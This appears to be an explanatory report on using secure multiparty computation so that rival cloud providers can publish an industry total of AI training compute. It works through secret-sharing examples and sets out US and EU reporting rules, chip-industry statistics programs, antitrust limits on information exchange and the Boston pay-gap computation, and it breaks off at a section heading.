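# Computing industry-wide AI training totals across rival cloud providers without revealing each firm's figures

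## The missing statistic and the basic method

Nobody publishes the total computing power used to train large AI models. A few cloud companies own much of the hardware. Each can work out its own part of the total but has reasons to keep it private. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing anything to each other beyond that result. Competing companies can use it to add up figures they would not share.

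### What would be counted, and who knows it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is a crude measure because it leaves out the quality of the data and the algorithms, but outsiders can track it over time. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write that each new generation of frontier models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. The missing statistic would give the number of large training runs each quarter and the total number of operations they used.

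In 2023, American officials set a cut-off for a "large" training run at 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department kept that threshold in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), alongside a hardware threshold covering clusters with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. At 40 percent of that speed, it would take about a month.

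The proposed rule also contains two conventions that any joint total would need. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and "training" includes later fine-tuning as well as the first and largest stage. If one provider counted the pair as one operation while its rivals counted two, its figure would be half what it should be, and nobody could detect the error from the total.

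Data centers for frontier models hold tens of thousands of AI chips and cost so much to build that many developers rent. Heim and colleagues' 2024 list of the biggest owners includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. It also includes Meta, which keeps its machines mostly for its own use, so a count of rented machines alone would miss some of the largest runs. An owner can measure usage without reading a customer's code or data, because it bills for chips by the hour and knows what hardware the customer ordered. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also says that data center operators naturally know how much compute their customers use, though turning chip-hours into operations takes some estimating.

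A competitor who saw a provider's figure every quarter could judge how much of the provider's capacity AI customers had taken up and whether its market share was growing. Sometimes the figure would also reveal a customer's training activity. Heim and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had ties to Amazon and Google. When one developer accounts for most of a provider's large runs, the provider's total is nearly that developer's total, and a jump in it suggests that a bigger model is coming.

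Giving the figure to a government raises other concerns, several of which the industry has stated publicly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted reports under the proposed rule to be confidential, secure and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Anthropic asked for secure handling, and OpenAI asked that officials use the data only to keep safe and reliable AI available.

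Foreign customers are a further difficulty. The US-China Business Council, commenting on a separate rule about identifying foreign users of American clouds, thought it "extremely unlikely" that customers would give providers proprietary details to pass on. It also pointed to the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers without legal process. Several trade associations warned, in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), that reporting on large AI models could damage relations with allies that rely on American clouds. (CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association.)

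These letters come from lobbyists, who can be expected to dwell on the risks, but the Commerce Department itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to store it. Most of the objections concern data about a named firm or customer, and an industry total names neither.

### What governments receive

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which was in force for just under fifteen months, directed the US Commerce Department to collect two kinds of information. Developers of the most capable models were to report their training activities and plans, security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large clusters were to report each cluster's location and computing power. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that allows the President to gather information about industries that matter to national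 defense. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing the most capable models or planning to do so.

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to make this routine. Any US company that planned, within six months, a training run above 10²⁶ operations or a cluster above the hardware threshold would have to notify the Bureau by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The trade association CCIA asked for semiannual or annual reports in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements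 for Advanced AI Models* (2024), and Anthropic also preferred reports twice a year.

Even in full operation, the rule might not have produced the statistic. It made whoever conducted a run responsible for reporting the run, and whoever possessed a cluster responsible for reporting the cluster. A cloud provider that rented out its machines would therefore have reported their capacity, not the number of operations its customers ran on them in a given quarter. The Bureau could have asked about usage, because the list of permitted questions was open-ended. But the Defense Production Act bars publication of such answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense, and the proposal included no plan to publish a total.

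Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon unless the next administration changed course, which it did. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The rule was still a proposal two months earlier, when the editors of AGORA, a database of AI laws, took the copy summarized in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal seems to have followed. The statute behind the 2024 survey may also change. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to rewrite it.

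The European Union has a threshold in force under Article 51 of its AI Act. Officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. This duty also falls on developers, model by model. As of late 2026, the Commission therefore learns of individual large models bound for the European market, while no federal rule in the United States appears to require regular reports of training compute. Neither arrangement produces a total for the training compute that cloud providers supply.

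### The case for a total

Heim and colleagues argue briefly for aggregated, anonymized usage statistics, which they suggest would show governments where AI development and its demand for compute are heading without exposing companies' confidential business. They have in mind the "compute divide", the gap between the compute that AI companies can afford and what academic researchers can, and they hope better data would help governments widen access and restrain monopoly.

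A total alone would do only part of this. It would show growth, and a government could compare it with forecasts. But it would not show an official worried about monopoly how concentrated the industry is, since a total of 100 units may come from four providers with 25 each or from one with 97 and three with 1 each. Measuring the compute divide would require separate totals for each kind of customer, such as companies and universities. Providers could compute these in the same way as the grand total, but each extra number they publish makes it easier to infer a provider's private figure.

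The same paper comes closest to proposing a joint computation when discussing customers who might split a training run among several providers to stay under a threshold. Heim and colleagues call for a technical framework for "secure and privacy-preserving information exchange between compute providers" that takes commercial secrets and antitrust law into account. They do not say which protocol to use or who should run it.

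Nobody seems to have publicly piloted the use of MPC to total cloud providers' training compute, or published a detailed design for doing so. Related proposals have other aims. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software from the organization OpenMined that combines MPC with other privacy tools so that outside researchers can study AI systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a plan for a data center that several countries verify together and that runs privacy-preserving computations to check compliance with international agreements. An article in Lawfare proposes similar techniques for a treaty between the United States and China. In the treaty schemes, one side proves something about its conduct to another, which is harder than adding a few numbers.

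It is also uncertain whether providers can produce these numbers. To total its training compute, a provider must distinguish training from running finished models and from non-AI work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists doing this reliably, without intruding on customers, as an unsolved problem. But Heim and colleagues think it is likely feasible for the largest training runs, using data that providers mostly collect already. The two views are compatible, since the statistic needs only the largest runs, and these are the easiest to recognize unless a customer disguises them.

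Multi-party computation (MPC) can produce an industry total without anyone having to see every firm's raw figure. The obvious alternative is a trusted collector that sees them all and promises to publish only sums, but that collector would have quarterly data on the whole market. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, in which whoever oversees a flow of information learns more than anyone else in it and could misuse that knowledge.

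### Adding four numbers that nobody sees

Suppose four providers, A, B, C and D, used 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of training compute last quarter, where a unit might be 10²⁵ operations. Each provider is a contributor, meaning a firm that supplies a private figure. Each also runs a computing server, a machine that works on pieces of the figures. An analyst, perhaps a national statistics office, should receive only the total of 100.

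The method is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal the number only when enough of them are combined. This section uses the additive version, which a Boston University lecture, *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, explains using the Boston pay-gap survey, where employers pooled salary data this way. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, which for non-negative whole numbers means keeping only the last three digits of every sum.

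Provider A draws three random numbers between 0 and 999, say 312, 875 and 46, which add up to 1,233. A then picks 807 as the fourth share, so that the total, 2,040, ends in 040. A keeps 312 on its own server and sends 875 to B's, 46 to C's and 807 to D's. The other providers do the same with their figures.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D | Row sum, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
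| Provider A | 312 | 875 | 46 | 807 | 40 |
| Provider B | 590 | 128 | 733 | 579 | 30 |
| Provider C | 64 | 951 | 287 | 718 | 20 |
| Provider D | 903 | 417 | 256 | 434 | 10 |
| Column sum, modulo 1,000 | 869 | 371 | 322 | 538 | **100** |

Each server now adds the shares in its own column and sends the analyst one number: 869, 371, 322 or 538. The analyst adds these four, gets 2,100, keeps the last three digits and has 100. No one has computed the row sums along the way, except each provider for its own row. The trick, if it is one, is that a table of numbers has the same grand total whether one adds along the rows first or down the columns first. The rows are secret and the column sums are harmless. In symbols, provider *i* splits its figure *x*ᵢ into shares *s*ᵢⱼ, one for each server *j*, with

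*x*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₁ + *s*ᵢ₂ + *s*ᵢ₃ + *s*ᵢ₄ (mod 1,000).

Server *j* reports the sum of *s*ᵢⱼ over all *i*, and the sum of those reports is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄.

The shares that A sends out reveal nothing about its figure, even if the servers of B, C and D pool them. Those servers hold 875, 46 and 807, which add up to 728 modulo 1,000. A's figure is 728 plus the share that A kept, again modulo 1,000. The kept share was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, and exactly one value would fit each figure A might have had, so the three shares are as consistent with 900 units as with 40. This protection does not depend on the difficulty of any mathematical problem, so a faster computer would not weaken it. The links between the servers do need ordinary encryption, because an eavesdropper who intercepted all three shares that A sent, and then broke into A's server for the fourth, could calculate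 A's figure.

The modulus has to be larger than any total that could arise. With a modulus of 1,000, a true total of 1,100 would also come out as 100. Real systems use a power of two. The common choice of 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, would be far too small for raw operation counts, so the providers could count in units of 10²⁴ operations or so, or use a larger modulus such as 2¹²⁸. To count the large runs as well, they would repeat the procedure with a second set of shares.

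MPC can in principle compute any function of the inputs, including the largest figure or a measure of market concentration. Addition is about the easiest case. In the example, the servers exchange no messages with each other after the shares are distributed, and each sends the analyst a single number.

### Who may cheat, and how many

The method's safety depends on what we assume about the server operators. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may break the rules in any way. The simple protocol above provides its full guarantees only against semi-honest parties. If the operator of server C reports 332 when the correct sum is 322, the analyst gets 110 and cannot detect the error. The Boston University lecture explains, for its own example, that an operator who tampers this way can spoil the result but still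 learns nothing about anyone's input. Stronger protocols add checks that expose the tampering, but they require more computation and more messages.

A contributor who lies about its own figure is a separate problem. If B splits 5 into shares when its true figure is 30, the total is 75 instead of 100. Checks on the servers do not catch this, because every later step is correct. Bluemke and colleagues discuss this problem as input verification. The usual tools for it are digital signatures and proofs that a hidden number has some required property.

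The method also assumes that the four servers do not all collude. The corruption threshold is the largest number of parties that can pool what they see without exposing anyone else's input. With four additive shares, the threshold is three servers, the highest possible, because those three still lack the fourth share. The drawback is that all four servers must take part, so if one goes offline after the shares have been sent, the total is lost. Other secret-sharing schemes let, for example, any three of four servers recover the secret. These schemes tolerate the loss of one server, but they also allow three dishonest operators to reveal every figure.

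### Two separate promises

The threshold of three holds when four outside bodies run the servers. When the providers run the servers themselves, B, C and D can work out A's figure without using A's shares. They subtract their own figures, 30, 20 and 10, from the published total of 100 and get 40. Any protocol that gives them the correct total lets them do this, because they need only the total and their own figures.

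Bluemke and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which lets the parties process information they cannot read, from output privacy, which prevents anyone from working backward from the result to the inputs. MPC provides input privacy but not output privacy. However secure the protocol, the published result can still reveal something about an input, which is called output leakage. The main tool against it is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to the result so that its distribution changes little when one protected unit, such as a firm or a customer, is removed from the data.

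The Boston University lecture says that MPC keeps private data hidden except for whatever one can infer from the output. The US Senate bill of 2022 that the lecture quotes for its definition of MPC describes a system that links and aggregates data "without transferring or otherwise revealing any private data". Taken literally, that is more than any such system can guarantee.

The exception matters a great deal when there are few contributors. Without colluding or breaking any rule, Provider D learns from the total that its three rivals used 90 units between them and that its own market share is a tenth. If only A and B took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total of 70 to get the other's, so the cryptography would hide their figures only from outsiders. Publishing the number of runs can also reveal private information. If the providers announce one large run in a quarter and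 a total of 40 units, they disclose the size of one provider's model.

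## Chip-industry statistics: rivals reporting to a trusted collector

Competitors can get a joint total without any cryptography if they send their figures to a trusted collector. Chipmakers have pooled their sales figures this way for about forty years. Until 2012, they also reported how much factory capacity they had and how much of it they used, which is closer to what cloud providers would count.

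### How chipmakers pool their sales

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) is a non-profit run by the companies whose sales it counts. It has two salaried employees. According to a WSTS overview, members must regularly report their revenue and pay fees, and in return they get everything it produces. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Definitive Dataset for Global Semiconductor Shipments* lists the monthly figures as shipment value, units shipped and average selling prices, broken down by product type, end use and region. The data cover more than 200 product lines, according to the association's *Market Data*, and outsiders can subscribe.

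WSTS receives only consolidated data. Members send their raw figures to three Data Collection Agents, who typically have the qualifications of certified public accountants and work at arm's length from both the members and WSTS. One agent combines the figures of Japanese companies, another those of European companies, and a third those of companies in the Americas and the rest of Asia. The third also combines the regional data into worldwide figures.

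WSTS divides the companies among regional agents rather than splitting up each number, as secret sharing does. Each agent can read everything from its own region, but a leak at one agent would not expose the other regions' raw figures. Cloud providers would gain little from a regional split, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are all American and one agent would see all four firms' figures.

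WSTS makes consolidation mandatory because its members compete. However, its public account of its governance gives no minimum number of companies for a published figure and no limit on one company's share of it. Such limits matter most when few companies make a product. In February 2012, Intel and AMD, which together made nearly all the processors in personal computers, confirmed that they had stopped reporting to WSTS. Either one could have estimated the other's sales by subtracting its own from a total for such processors. It is unclear whether they stopped for that reason, but *SIA committed to data programs, says chief*, a trade-press report, describes the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) as looking for a way to pool microprocessor sales figures that both companies would be comfortable with.

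WSTS could carry on without them. It had more than 50 contributors, which it said accounted for about three quarters of the world's chip sales, and it scaled up their figures to estimate the rest. But Intel alone made up roughly a sixth of global sales, so WSTS now had to estimate much more of the market.

### The capacity statistics that ended

The capacity program, Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), ended because participants left. Circuits Assembly's *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Capacity and Utilization* describes a quarterly report on how many silicon wafers integrated-circuit makers could start processing and how much of that capacity they used. A cloud equivalent would report how many AI chips providers own and what share are in use.

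The Taiwanese companies Nanya, TSMC and UMC disappeared from the membership list in the second quarter of 2011. TSMC and UMC were the two largest foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs), with 2010 revenues of $13.3 billion and $4.0 billion. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that their absence made comparisons with earlier quarters invalid in most categories.

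On February 29, 2012, the SIA published the figures for the last quarter of 2011 and announced that it would publish no more. In a notice quoted in *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), it blamed "significant changes in the SICAS program participation base in 2011" but did not explain why the companies had left. The SIA's president, Brian Toohey, said the association was looking for other ways to keep reporting capacity and utilization.

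The SIA's explanation concerns membership, not a leak or breach of trust. MPC might have kept the companies in if they distrusted the collector, but it could not have helped with a company that saw no benefit in taking part. A total for cloud providers would be even more fragile because it would have only a handful of contributors, and losing one large provider could make the series useless.

### When rivals may exchange figures

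Even if no raw figure leaks, competition law may restrict what the firms can publish together. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can violate it even without an agreement on prices.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing in a case against the data company Agri Stats, explains that firms tend to compete less hard when they can observe each other's prices and output. A company may decide against a price cut if it expects rivals to notice and match it. Firms that already collude can use shared data to catch a member that cheats, and other firms may find collusion more attractive if they can police it.

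The department judges exchanges case by case, asking how sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable the data are, and whether customers can get them too. It treats output as sensitive because a firm that knows its rivals' output can better predict their prices, and it warns that even averages can carry a risk. Reliability counts against an exchange because competitors act more readily on figures they trust. An auditor who checked every provider's compute figure would therefore make the total more useful to a cartel as well as to governments.

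American firms once had a more definite rule. In a 1996 policy on health care, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" of price and wage surveys that they would not challenge except in extraordinary circumstances. A third party, such as a trade association, university or government agency, had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of it. The results also had to be combined so that nobody could work out a particular contributor's prices or wages.

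The safety zone covered only prices and pay in health care. But Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Withdraws Three Health Care Policy Statements* (2023) notes that companies in many sectors relied on it when they designed their own exchanges. The Boston pay-gap survey also required at least five contributors. Surveys outside the zone could still be lawful if their benefits outweighed the harm to competition, and the agencies thought public surveys not initiated by health care providers might raise no concern.

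The Department of Justice withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling the old guidance "overly permissive" on information sharing in *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*. The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2023, according to Frier Levitt's *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges*. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

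Under new leadership, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice opened an inquiry in February 2026 into replacing the 2000 guidelines, and listed data sharing among the possible topics. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asked the agencies in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to restore the 1996 conditions as a starting point. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until they finish, a cloud provider's lawyers have to reason from recent cases.

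### The warning from Agri Stats

Agri Stats collected data on chicken, pork and turkey directly from meat processors' accounting systems. It audited the data, converted them to common measures and sold detailed reports back to the processors. Economic Liberties (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the government's settlement, puts the participants' share of American sales at more than 90 percent for chicken and turkey and 80 percent for pork. Some reports covered the previous week. Some product categories had only two participants, and the reports usually named them. Agri Stats refused to sell the same information to grocery stores and restaurants.

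The Department of Justice sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined. Much of the case concerned prices, but the evidence on output is closer to cloud providers' situation. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), quotes the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms telling investors in 2009, "It makes no sense for us to ramp up." He had seen from Agri Stats that his competitors were not planning to increase production. A cloud provider deciding whether to build another data center could use an industry total similarly, although the total would reveal much less about who was building what.

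The government's economist, Marc Rysman, estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when the processors stopped participating. Agri Stats argued that no empirical evidence showed market-wide price increases or cuts in output, and compared its reports to ordinary industry benchmarking. The judge refused to decide the case for Agri Stats without a trial. The two sides then settled, so no court has ruled on Rysman's estimates.

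Under the proposed settlement of May 7, 2026, Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports. It may still report production and costs, mostly as industry or quartile averages, without giving the number or names of the participants. Those figures must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old where they reflect production decisions. Agri Stats must also offer most of the reports for sale to anyone. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) infers that enforcers may accept some benchmarking between competitors if the data are sufficiently aggregated. It cites Express Markets (EMI), an Agri Stats subsidiary that may keep selling its broader price reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* explains that EMI's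 reports were not the focus of the case because they are less detailed and anyone can buy them.

Agri Stats has had to follow these terms since the court approved an interim order on May 18. As of early December 2026, the judge does not appear to have entered the final judgment. Private suits have continued alongside the government's. DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026) reported that Agri Stats settled several of them between March and May. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reported that consumers asked a court in August for final approval of another settlement. In October, a federal judge in Illinois allowed some turkey buyers' claims against Tyson and another company to go to trial but ruled for other defendants, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*.

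### Aggregated data under European law

The European Union's equivalent of the Sherman Act rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors). *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), an EU note to the OECD, summarizes them. Aggregated data that nobody can easily trace to a particular firm are less likely than individual firms' data to reduce uncertainty about competitors' strategies. But in some markets, such as "a tight and stable oligopoly", even aggregated data may help firms collude.

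The cloud market is tight, but it is harder to call stable while demand for AI grows so fast. In a flat market, providers could infer from a jump in the total that one of them had expanded, and the others could respond. They could infer much less from the same jump in a market that is growing quickly. If growth slowed, the statistic could become riskier without any change in how the providers compiled it.

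The Commission also treats information about capacity and production as commercially sensitive. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* lists exchanges of information on current and future production capacities among those the Commission has treated as restrictions "by object", meaning it does not have to prove any actual effect on the market. Providers would therefore be safer totaling the compute they supplied in a past quarter than the compute they plan to supply. Under the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, companies could have reported planned training runs in confidence, but publishing a total of those plans would be much riskier under competition law.

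Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines* explains that, for pooled data, the guidelines recommend that each participant see only its own information and the final aggregate. They suggest using trustees when competitors have to hand over sensitive figures. The Commission also worries that exclusion from a pool can put a rival at a disadvantage. For that reason, it took up the case of an Irish pool of car insurance claims data whose members held 98 percent of the market. Publishing the compute total would avoid most of that problem.

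### The old conditions applied to cloud providers

Few concentrated industries could meet the 1996 conditions. Among *n* contributors, the largest must supply at least 1/*n* of the total. With three contributors, the largest supplies at least a third, so they always fail the 25 percent test. Four pass it only if their figures are all equal, and they still fail the five-firm test. Five pass both tests only if the largest supplies between 20 and 25 percent.

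Cloud providers are much less equal than that. Synergy Research Group estimated that in mid-2025 Amazon received about 30 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft about 20 percent and Google about 13 percent. At that share, Amazon would fail the 25 percent test even if every provider contributed. If only those three took part, they would supply about 48, 32 and 21 percent of the total.

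Revenue is only a rough guide to training compute. It includes storage, websites and other work unrelated to AI, and it leaves out the machines that Google and Meta use for themselves. Training compute may be split more evenly or less evenly among the providers than revenue is, and no public source shows which.

The Agri Stats settlement has looser limits. A typical statistic in its reports needs data from three processors, none contributing more than 70 percent. A new product category in EMI's price reports needs data from five, none contributing more than 50 percent. The table applies each set of limits to the three-provider case and the earlier four-provider example.

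| Limits | Fewest firms | Largest share | Three firms at 48, 32 and 21% | Four firms at 40, 30, 20 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 safety zone | 5 | 25% | Fail both | Fail both |
| Agri Stats reports | 3 | 70% | Pass | Pass |
| New EMI categories | 5 | 50% | Too few firms | Too few firms |

A cloud total that met the Agri Stats limits would not necessarily be lawful. Those limits bind one company, in a settlement meant to end its particular conduct, and they come with other restrictions, including one that hides who contributed to each statistic. Cloud providers could hardly hide who contributed, because the owners of the big data centers are well known.

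Delaying publication would help somewhat. A total published on the day a quarter ended would contain data about 45 days old on average. Waiting another three months would meet the 1996 condition and still show governments the trend. But the Department of Justice warns that data several months old can reflect current conditions when contracts come up for renewal only once or twice a year. The European guidelines suggest that data become historical once their age is several times the average contract length. Large customers often reserve cloud capacity for a year or more, so a three-month delay is short by that measure.

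### What MPC changes in law

With MPC, no collector holds everyone's raw data. Agri Stats employees could advise several competing processors because the company had all their accounts, and it could produce a new report whenever customers wanted one. An MPC system would compute only what the participants had agreed in advance, unless the server operators colluded. It would also enforce the Commission's advice on data pools by technical means, since each provider would see only its own figure and the total.

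Competition authorities, however, look mainly at what the firms learn and how they can use it. RealPage sold American landlords software that combined information about competitors' leases and recommended rents. The US Department of Justice objected even though an algorithm did the combining, and in a November 2025 settlement RealPage agreed not to use competitors' pricing information when it makes recommendations. A department official has since told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The European Union likewise treats sharing information through a common algorithm as an indirect exchange between competitors. If an industry total helped cloud providers coordinate, encrypting the inputs would therefore be a weak defense, especially when each provider can subtract its own figure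 from the total.

A trusted collector checks the 25 percent limit on concentration by looking at the figures. With MPC, servers could test the same limit using secret shares of the figures and release the total only if no provider exceeded it, though this takes more computation than adding the figures. Refusing to release the total would reveal that one provider had more than a quarter of it.

In October 2026, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown in development. An industry total for training compute would help members of such a pact see whether someone was breaking it, but not who. This is close to the monitoring the Department of Justice describes in its account of collusion. It could be a reason to publish the total if the companies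 get an exemption, but otherwise it gives providers a reason to be careful about starting the project themselves.

Providers would be in a stronger position if a government agency requested the statistic, chose the calculation and published the result for everyone at once, but the request would not give them immunity. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that Article 101 still applies when regulation requires companies to share information, and that they should share only what the regulation demands. In the United States, providers could also use the Department of Justice's business review procedure to describe the protocol and planned output and ask about its enforcement intentions before they act.

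## The Boston pay-gap computation

Boston's employers agreed to pool their payroll data but could not find anyone willing to hold it, whereas the chip industry had found accountants to hold every company's sales figures. In 2015, Boston University solved this problem with a form of MPC that runs in a web browser, and employers in the area still use it to measure the gap between men's and women's pay.

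### Why nobody would hold the data

Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, set up a taskforce on women in the workforce in 2013, and his successor, Marty Walsh, created the Boston Women's Workforce Council in 2014. The council asked employers to sign the 100% Talent Compact, a pledge to investigate the causes of the pay gap, try evidence-based remedies and contribute data to a report on the area's progress. A third party would compile the report without identifying any employer's data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018), which record a talk by the Boston University team. More than 200 companies signed.

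The third party's lawyers then balked. If hackers got hold of the data, 200 companies and their employees could sue whoever had stored it. Leaving out company names would not have helped much, because outsiders could identify a publicly traded company from its number of employees and salary spending, which they already know. Bestavros, Lapets and Varia write in *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics* (2017) that a major local university, originally enlisted to do the study, was among those unwilling to accept the liability.

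Employers supported the project in principle but feared that sharing payroll data would cause legal and commercial trouble, according to a case study for the Open Data Institute in *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024). Evidence of a pay gap can bring bad publicity or a lawsuit even if the collector never leaks the data. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, quote the council's executive director, Christina Knowles, describing more than a year of "fruitless pursuit" of a method that would keep employers' data confidential.

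Boston University already worked with the city and proposed MPC when it heard about the problem. Its researchers then spent nearly two years talking to executives, human resources managers and lawyers, often with only a whiteboard or slides. They picked one of the simplest protocols, partly so that these people could follow it. In the version for lay audiences, each employer tells one party a lie and another party how far the lie is from the truth. Someone who knows the sum of the lies and the sum of the differences can work out the true total.

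### How the masks work

The employers are the contributors. The university runs a computing server, and the council is the analyst. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, set out the protocol, which has five steps:

1. The council's browser generates a key pair for RSA, a standard encryption method. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The council keeps the private key, sends the public key to the server and emails employers a code for the session.
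2. Each employer's browser draws a random number, the mask, adds it to the pay figure and sends the masked figure to the server.
3. The browser encrypts the mask with the council's public key and sends that to the server too. The server stores it for the council but cannot read it.
4. When the collection ends, the server adds up the masked figures.
5. The council downloads the masked total and all the encrypted masks. It decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts their sum from the masked total.

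Suppose employer A pays its female managers a total of $420,000 a year and employer B pays its female managers a total of $350,000. Both count in thousands of dollars and do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, as in the earlier example with four cloud providers.

| | Pay | Mask | Masked pay, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 420 | 815 | 235 |
| Employer B | 350 | 267 | 617 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000 | **770** | 82 | 852 |

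The server sees 235 and 617 and reports 852. The council sees the masks, 815 and 267, which add up to 82 modulo 1,000. It subtracts 82 from 852 and gets 770, the two employers' combined pay. In symbols, employer *i* with pay *d*ᵢ and mask *m*ᵢ sends *r*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ, and the council computes

Σ*r*ᵢ − Σ*m*ᵢ = Σ*d*ᵢ.

This is additive secret sharing with two shares, the masked figure and the mask. Either one alone is a random number. The council therefore does more than receive the answer, because it also holds one of the two shares of every figure. (The real software would refuse to produce a total for only two employers.)

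A real session uses a much larger modulus, such as 2⁶⁴, and repeats the sum for every cell of a spreadsheet in which employers break pay down by gender, ethnicity and job level. The spreadsheet closely resembles the EEO-1 form that American companies already use to report their workforce to the federal government.

The Boston protocol sends the encrypted masks through the server for convenience. An older protocol for secret sums passes a running total from one participant to the next, so everyone has to take part in sequence, and a single correction means starting again. In Boston, an employer can log in at any time during a collection window of about two weeks, submit its figures and leave. If it finds a mistake, it can submit again, and the new entry replaces the old one. If an employer never submits, the total for the rest is still correct.

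The masked figures and the encrypted masks sit on the same machine, so anyone who copies its files has both shares of every figure, and only RSA encryption protects the masks. Unlike the shares in the four-provider example, the Boston data stay secret only while nobody can break the council's key. The 2016 software used 1,024-bit keys, which were already short for the time.

### What employers had to trust

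Lapets and colleagues claim protection against a semi-honest adversary that corrupts at most one party and chooses that party in advance. The corruption threshold is therefore one, compared with three in the example with four servers.

The server and the council could work out an employer's pay figures if they colluded. If the university showed the council A's masked figure of 235, the council could subtract the mask, 815, and get 420 modulo 1,000, which is A's true pay. The server could keep only a running total and discard each masked figure as it arrives. Lapets and colleagues point out that this would make cheating harder for a malicious council but would not rule it out. Adding a second analyst would help more, since employers would then need only one of the two analysts to be honest.

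As in the four-provider example, the protocol could not detect a server that reported the wrong sum. Protocols that resist malicious parties usually need a list of participants in advance and a way to tell who submitted each input. The Boston team wanted neither requirement, because they did not know how many employers would take part and preferred not to link submissions to the companies that sent them. They also assumed that the university would not switch the server off.

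The total also depends on employers reporting honestly. The spreadsheet highlights entries that look wrong before the employer submits them, but nobody can inspect them afterward, and one badly mistyped figure can ruin the total. Cryptographic proofs about hidden inputs can catch some of these errors, but the Boston software did not use them.

### The minimum of five

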